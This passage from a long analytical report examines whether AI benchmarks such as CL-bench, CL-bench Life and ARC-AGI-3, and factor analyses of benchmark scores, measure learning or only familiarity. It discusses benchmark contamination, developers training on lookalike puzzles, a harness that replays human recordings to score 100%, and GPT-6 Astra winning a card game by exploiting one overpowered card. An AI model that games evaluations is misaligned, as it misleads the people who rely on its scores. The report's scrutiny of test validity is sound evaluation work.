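| Ben accepts in writing on 5 March and Ana doesn't reply | 12 March | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben accepts in writing on 5 March and Ana doesn't reply | 16 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, Ben's acceptance is a new offer to Ana, and her ten days run until 15 March. Only this case distinguishes a system that applies the rules from one that copies the example. The system that ignores the text still gets two answers right, and the one that copies the example gets three right.

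Detailed grading criteria help with the last case, where all three systems give the right answer. A criterion could require the answer to say that the contract began on 15 March because Ana had not replied. A system using ordinary law would give 5 March instead.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. A system that answers "yes" in the third case may have applied ordinary law instead of the third rule, or it may have missed that rule in a long document. Tests that change a familiar convention in a short prompt, such as base-nine addition, largely avoid this problem.

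### What went wrong on CL-bench

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of a chain of causes in a long text or broke a rule the text stated explicitly.

GPT-5.1 ignored relevant information in 55.3% of its failures, misused it in 61.5%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain more than one kind of error. Weaker models ignored information more often, but all ten models misused it at similar rates.

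One task supplies the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command called `force_launch_override()`. The manual contains no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the drone's number, the destination and the required request for airspace clearance. The response met two of the four criteria and received no credit.

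The model had evidently learned something from the manual. CL-bench gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 criteria. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% therefore doesn't mean it failed to learn from three-quarters of the texts. Some answers lost credit for formatting errors, which have little to do with learning a new rule.

The models did worst in the category where they had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulation, averaging 11.8%. The other three categories mostly state the relevant rules outright, but scores there still varied widely by type of task. Every model scored over 29% on the rule-system tasks about laws and regulations, which mostly require finding and applying explicit provisions. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on tasks that required legal advice about a complicated situation.

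Dou and colleagues did not test people, so the scores can't show that models learn from texts worse than people do. The experts who wrote the material already knew the answers, and a newcomer might lack the background to understand some of it.

Developers have since released stronger models than the ten in the study, but the benchmark is public and may be in the training data of any model trained after February 2026.

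### Long documents

All the models solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by over 20 points between the groups with the shortest and longest inputs. The exact lengths are unclear, because the paper says the longest group starts at 120,000 tokens but elsewhere gives 65,000 as the maximum input. A model might fail a task because it overlooked one rule in a long text, even if it could understand every rule.

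The comparison doesn't isolate length, because the longer texts come with different tasks. Texts in the hardest category average 16,700 tokens, about twice the average for texts about specialist knowledge. To measure the effect of length, testers could ask a model the same question twice, once with the full document and once with only the relevant pages. If it succeeded only with the relevant pages, its problem would be finding the rule rather than applying it.

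### CL-bench Life: ordinary texts

In April 2026, the same group released *CL-bench Life*, which has 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria. Its texts are group chats, personal notes, fitness logs and other everyday records. In one task, the model has to read a long chat in which a book club's plans keep changing and work out when and where the club is meeting.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best with 19.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.9%. The ten models averaged 13.8%. Without the texts, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%.

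Length explains less here, since GPT-5.4 did best on texts over 32,000 tokens, solving 23.1% of those tasks. It misused information in 79.7% of its failures and ignored it in 36.0%. In group chats, models often misidentified who was in charge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the person who had created a work channel as the senior member of the team, when somebody else made the final decisions.

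These results make unfamiliar knowledge a less likely explanation for the low CL-bench scores. Training data includes many group chats and to-do lists, and planning a dinner requires no new laws or definitions, yet models scored no higher on these tasks than on fictional legal systems. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but models seem to have difficulty combining scattered details even when the subject is familiar. CL-bench has no matched version with ordinary laws and real products, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the new rules.

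Strict scoring lowers the result here too. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of the tasks, but met all of them on only 19%.

### Grading by another model

Many of these tasks have no single correct wording, so both benchmarks use GPT-5.1 to check each answer against the criteria. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 also graded its own answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its grading over 90% of the time, which suggests little bias towards its own answers. People who checked 100 of its gradings found over 90% of them accurate.

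But the average pass rate is only 17.2%, so a grader that failed every answer without reading it would be right about 83% of the time. Even a few grading errors could also change the scores considerably. If a tenth of the verdicts on GPT-5.1 were wrong, all in the same direction, its true score could be as low as 14% or as high as 34%.

*CL-bench Life* uses a better measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93.2% of verdicts. The reported kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance:

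**κ = (0.932 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.72**

So the two graders achieved about 72% of the possible improvement over chance. This is substantial agreement, but it's less impressive than 93.2% sounds.

Two graders can also agree and both be wrong if a criterion is faulty. On *CL-bench Life*, the grader was given only the answer and the criteria, because adding the question and the text made it more likely to fail to follow its instructions. It therefore couldn't detect a criterion that contradicted the text. It could also reject a correct answer that the criteria didn't anticipate, as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code.

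## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The tests described so far all include a stated goal, and many also include a manual or a set of rules. ARC-AGI-3 has neither. The model is placed in a small game and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar systems, or training may have made this kind of game familiar.

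### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, which defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle in the first two tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

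The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the games, also describes how systems caught up with the earlier puzzles. In 2020, the winning program in the first competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering, produced a score of 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on both sets by July 2026.

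The foundation suspects that these scores partly reflect practice. A developer could prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them, by having it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle would closely resemble some the model had practised. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not.

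Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which colour each number stands for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material and that the model recognised the format from the numbers alone. It doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score, since a model could pick up the colour code from public software without practising on millions of puzzles. But the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition did generate lookalike puzzles to train a small model, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's results, concludes that leading models' reasoning is still limited by what their training covered,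 and that this has created new forms of contamination.

### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the agent receives a picture of the grid, sometimes with a short animation, and takes one action. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In the prompt, the model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not how to win.

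The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out what each key does, notice that the picture in the top left corner is the target, and line up the container before pouring.

The games rely only on basic notions that people have without special knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or have an inside, things fall and bounce, and some things act with a purpose. They contain no letters, digits or recognisable pictures such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a name, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

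Every game has several levels, the first of which is an easy introduction. Later levels combine what the player has already learned. The designers rejected games that could be won by luck. Random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, although the introductory levels can be easier (in one game, ls20, the chance is 1 in 355). The foundation also checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, since that would mean the games were probably too similar.

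The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the foundation's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately share little with them in how they work. This is the foundation's main defence against the kind of practice it suspects took place on the earlier tests.

### What people achieved

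The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco without instructions, usually for no more than 20 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games to choose these 135, and sent a game back to its designers if too few people could finish it. This makes sense for a test of things that people find easy and machines find hard, but it gives people an advantage in the comparison, because the designers never had to show that an AI system could solve a game.

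### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person playing for the first time:

**level score = (human actions / AI actions)²**

If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that needed 20 would get 25%. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time before each move.

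The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at launch, when the human figure came from the second-best of the ten players and a level score could not exceed 1. The April version of the paper uses a less demanding figure, roughly the median of the people who completed the level. It also lets the ratio reach 1.15 before it is squared, so very efficient play on one level can make up for inefficient play on another. (The paper gives 115% as the highest level score, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%.) No game can count for more than 100%.

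Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

The official test also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions. In the example above, it would stop the agent after 50 actions, and the agent would score zero. An agent that completed only the first levels, at the slowest permitted pace, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27%. The scores below 1% at launch are therefore about what a model would get for slowly completing only those levels.

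Squaring also makes scores rise more steeply than the number of games solved. A model that finished every level of every game using three times as many actions as a person would score 11%.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table shows the main results on the private games. The third column has scores from the foundation's own setup, now called the Standard harness. The fourth has scores from setups that preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

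| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

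The early models failed partly because they could not combine their observations. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to do one before the other to copy the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar mistake with Box's new Hubs. Knowing a lot about video games lowered the models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

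### What each harness remembers

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same games, run with different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so the reasoning behind each move is lost. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that testers cannot read. It also uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long session so that the model can still use them.

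An agent might test whether a block can pass through a wall and find that it can't. In the Standard harness, if it doesn't write down the result, it may repeat the test 20 moves later. Each repeat uses more actions, which lowers the score sharply because the scoring formula is squared.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
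|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and made the test cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter harness, more reasoning made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Much of the shortfall in the Standard harness therefore seems to come from forgetting rather than an inability to understand the games.

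The choice of harness had already caused an argument in July. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but OpenAI reported 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one disputed point was whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's models already had. Chollet responded that general settings are acceptable if the developer offers them to every customer, but that settings or software made for ARC-AGI-3 are not.

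By that standard, the 99.9% is a legitimate result, and it's the better guide to what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, since every model gets the same minimal interface. Constantin warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With preserved reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although OpenAI ran the Sol test itself.

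Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, but it was more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received $115–$140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Harnesses built for the games

The foundation keeps software tailored to the benchmark off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it. It also cites a pre-launch experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses but gave them only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model search its record of past moves by writing Python code. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

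The foundation then tried the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The paper concludes that success on games the harness designers had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's launch report describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar.

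But neither game is among the three the paper lists. Unless the Duke team had already encountered TR87 in some other form, its harness worked very well on one new game and failed on another. Those results still show how little one can infer from a single success, but they don't compare a known game with an unknown one.

The result on TR87 also shows that the model could make sense of the pictures and controls in at least some games, but lacked a way to store and search its own history. Similarly, GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in the esoteric programming languages when it had a workspace and a reference card, but scored under 0.3% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had neither tools nor a stated goal.

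High scores on the public games are very weak evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several self-reported scores of 99% or more from July, when the best official score on the private games was about 30%. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize itself released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of human players.

Some of the methods are still interesting. An entry called Retrodict makes the model check each rule it infers against everything that has happened so far before it can take another action. Another entry builds a working copy of the game in Python and plans its moves there. The foundation expects the best of these ideas to become part of the models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning did.

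### How Astra modelled the games

Astra seems to do something similar without an outside harness. The foundation found that Astra used logical rules to describe how a game worked and invented a shorthand to track the current position. In its notes on the game s5i5, for example, it recorded the level, which way a central hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and which control performed each operation. Opus 4.7 had failed at cd82 because it lacked this kind of connected description.

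Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomes the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and that the answer is unknown. He also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. The notes show that the model can write down the rules of a game accurately, but not whether it learned to do so from a broad range of problems or from practice with games like these.

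### Better learners or a familiar format

Pure memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because only the foundation and its testers had played the private games. Astra must have worked out at least some of the rules during the session. The semi-private games pass through the companies' own systems during testing, and the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks. But a leak would have to be extensive to account for 99.9%, and the fully private games don't carry that risk.

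Newer models also do better on other tests of learning by trial and error. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every episode in which the tool names were scrambled, while several older models completed none. At least some of this improvement probably helped with the games.

However, the format is public even though the rules are secret, so anyone can study the 25 public games and the published design principles and then produce similar games. The foundation's paper lists training on such games as one of two kinds of overfitting that the foundation tries to keep off its official leaderboard "to the extent possible". The foundation can refuse to use a custom harness, but it has much less control over what companies train on.

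Practice on similar games could raise a model's score on a private game without revealing any of its rules. Suppose a level takes 10 moves for a player who understands it, and a person needs 10 more to work out the rules, for a total of 20. A model that spends 30 moves exploring takes 40 in total and scores 25%. A second model has learned from thousands of similar games to try each key once and look for a target picture. If it explores for only 10 moves, it matches the person's total of 20 and scores 100%.

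The second model has still learned the rules of a new game, but part of its speed comes from knowing what such games are usually like. The human testers had not seen the format before the test, though many had presumably played other video games.

The foundation's competition gives an idea of how far special preparation can go. Entries have to run offline, and the winners publish their code. Tufa Labs won the interim round, which ended on 30 June, with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The foundation announced the final results on 4 December, and Tufa Labs won again with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The runner-up, Fields Model, finished 1.40 points behind and 11.86 points ahead of the third-placed team from NVIDIA, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, which implies scores of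 about 71% and 59%. None of the 4,923 teams claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, slightly less than Tufa Labs' winning entry, although the games and software were different. Tufa Labs' entry could adapt to games it had never seen, but it was built for this kind of game. A system can therefore score in the seventies without anything like the general abilities of a leading commercial model, so a similar score from such a model may not reflect those abilities.

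The same is true of ARC-AGI-2. Fields Model scored 91.25% on it in December, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Four teams passed the 85% mark that had been in place since the competition began.

The timing fits both explanations. Scores began to climb about three months after the games became public, which gave developers time to train on similar ones, but the models were also improving at many other things. Chollet mentions long discussions with OpenAI about how to test its models, which shows that the company paid attention to the benchmark but not that it trained on similar games. To settle the matter, a company would have to compare two versions of the same model, only one of them trained on games of this type, and none has published such a comparison.

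The evidence from Gemini 3 makes it plausible that any leading model has some familiarity with the format, but that evidence involves the older puzzles and a different company's model. There is no similar evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Results on the private games are strong evidence that recent models can learn the rules of a new game quickly when they can keep their reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same with a system that looks nothing like these games.

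### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might later see it as marking the arrival of artificial general intelligence. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But the foundation refused to call the result AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic and don't capture the complexity of the real world.

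In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can answer a question. GPT-5 struggled badly with undocumented chess engines partly because a weak engine sometimes plays a good move. Office work is also unpredictable, because colleagues change their minds and software can fail for reasons unrelated to the last click.

The refusal also follows from the foundation's definition of AGI, a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Matching people at one type of game covers a small part of that. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering rules that a designer has already written.

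## Whether scores on familiar benchmarks track a general ability

The best argument for familiar benchmarks is that their scores mostly correlate. A model that does well on coding tests usually does well on science questions and office tasks too. If a single ability accounts for all these scores, they should also help predict how well the model does on unfamiliar work.

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation for all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, had a median of 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

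### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for this agreement. Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Coding | Office work | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The average on each test is 50. The squared distances of the 12 scores from 50 add up to 6,800, a measure of how much the scores vary. If we predict each model's three scores from its own average, the four science predictions are exactly right and the other eight are each off by 10 points, so the squared errors add up to 800. One number per model therefore accounts for 6,000 of the 6,800, or 88% of the variation.

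Models A and D are better at coding, while B and C are better at office work. A second number for that difference would account for the remaining 12%.

With real data, a computer calculates how much weight to give each test. This version of the method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. Researchers commonly keep a factor only if it's larger than random numbers would produce.

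Psychologists developed these methods for human test scores. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore show a strong general factor and still be unable to do many things.

### How much one factor explains

Most analyses of language models' test scores find one large factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac estimated that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another dataset, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

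An older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A set of tests has to cover most of the relevant abilities before factor analysis can show how they are related, and psychologists needed decades to develop such a set for people.

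Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined benchmarks of paid work, using 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11. A plain average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 81%. Because the 11 included the other economic benchmarks, the test doesn't show how well academic scores alone would have predicted them.

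### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of a single factor into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

**expected score = σ(α × (C − D))**

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%.

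A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't really capture what a model can do, but it works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the misses suggest specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

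The index reflects only the benchmarks that go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet too easy and widely used. It acknowledges that developers can get a higher index than they should by optimising for particular benchmarks. Developers have the most reason to train for widely used benchmarks.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices therefore can't show whether the three fields are improving together.

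### What remains after the first factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks such as OSWorld but weaker at vision and, apparently, advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

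Epoch AI discusses two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so we can't easily use them to identify which explanation is right.

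Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not automatically become exceptional at maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, though that data might also improve performance on other tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question.

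### Age, size and training

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test, as Epoch AI notes. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. When he removed the trend over time, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real fall.

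The factor may still be real, since newer models are better at many things and Zhu acknowledges that his adjustment removes some genuine progress. Model size raises the same problem. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, but a larger model may be better at learning new things or may simply have retained more of its training data.

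Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. Suppose models A to D scored 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% on a test in an undocumented field. The rank correlation with their averages in the table above would be a perfect 1, but the best model would fail 92% of the tasks. Familiar benchmarks could therefore predict which model will do best on unfamiliar work without showing that any model can do it. Models with similar scores on familiar benchmarks can also differ greatly on unfamiliar tasks, as the six agents did in the esoteric programming languages.

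### Obscure games and less common languages

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. This is hard to do because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data left out.

Some evidence suggests that models have broad ability. Epoch AI reports that they have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, even though developers probably haven't trained them on that game after pretraining. On MirrorCode, where models must build large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. Epoch AI concludes that the models' reasoning is "already quite flexible".

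Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes tests on *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game. Models received the rulebook and a card database, played the game 10 or 30 times, and could take notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. None of the four clearly improved with practice.

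Much of the game depends on avoiding fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play led to 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, even though 80% of their attempts were only for practice. Epoch AI reads this as evidence that training data still limits what models can do. Poor exploration might also explain the results, and the only human comparison came from one experienced player.

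Newer models have had more success. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding and using such a card takes some skill, but a player who relies on it may never master the rest of the game. According to the same page, leading models now win over 90% of games of *Slay the Spire* at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas a few months earlier they could barely win. *Slay the Spire* is far better known than the first game, so this gain is weaker evidence that the models can learn something new.

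### METR's comparison of domains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people with the relevant expertise take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes on software and research tasks.

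METR fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With the average slope for its software tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

A horizon in minutes is easier to interpret than a number on Epoch AI's scale, but it requires data on how long the tasks take humans, and an index that doesn't need those times can combine many more benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this trade-off. The two measures agree well, with the index explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. But METR's tasks are mostly software too, so the agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

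METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete half the time, on existing benchmarks from several fields. On science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and website use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming might have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes on these tasks. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months by a different measure.

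The estimates are rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume that success fell with task length as it does in software. Questions about longer videos weren't much harder, so a time horizon made little sense for them. The gap also may not come from unfamiliarity, because OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Computer use has since caught up considerably, at least on the short tasks in the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of even the tasks shorter than 45 minutes. Their computer-use horizon was therefore probably below 45 minutes under that benchmark's strict scoring, less than half of o3's software horizon a year earlier.

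A developer can evidently close much of a performance gap once it has a benchmark and a reason to train for it. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field because they are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also says that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mainly on skills these benchmarks barely test. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes its main tasks as largely limited to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

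### Documented work and familiar-looking tools

Familiar benchmarks can be worth using even if their scores don't reflect a general ability, because a model that is good at well-documented work is useful however it learned to do that work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to come with real usefulness. But they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

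The same argument applies to many risks. Attackers often target widely used software, and a model that can break into it is dangerous whether it works out the attack or recalls one. A high score on a familiar cybersecurity test is therefore good evidence of a threat. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe because, as Epoch AI notes, tests before release can't set an upper limit on the abilities of a model that can improve through repeated attempts.

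New tools also tend to resemble old ones. A programmer who knows ten languages will usually learn the eleventh quickly, and this is a real skill even though it came from experience. Broad training could make a model general in the same way. The results on MirrorCode fit this view, as do the large gains that agents made in Cangjie once they had documentation and could run their code. But similarity can also mislead a model, as it did with Box's new Hubs.

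How far this goes depends on how many fields developers can cover in training. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how much can come from putting "an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. If models carry over little from one field to another, developers will have to pay to cover each new field separately. They may be able to afford this for most large industries, but probably not for every in-house system, obscure game or small profession.

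A person can usually become competent at an unfamiliar task without anyone having prepared them for it. The claim that a model could do the same, wherever a person could learn, needs evidence from fields its developers have not trained it for. High scores on familiar benchmarks make the claim more plausible, but a model could score well on all of them and still play its thirtieth game of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* no better than its first.

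## A test that could separate retrieval from learning

No existing test rules out every other explanation for a score, but most get at least one thing right. The table compares nine designs, and its last column gives the main rival explanation each leaves open.

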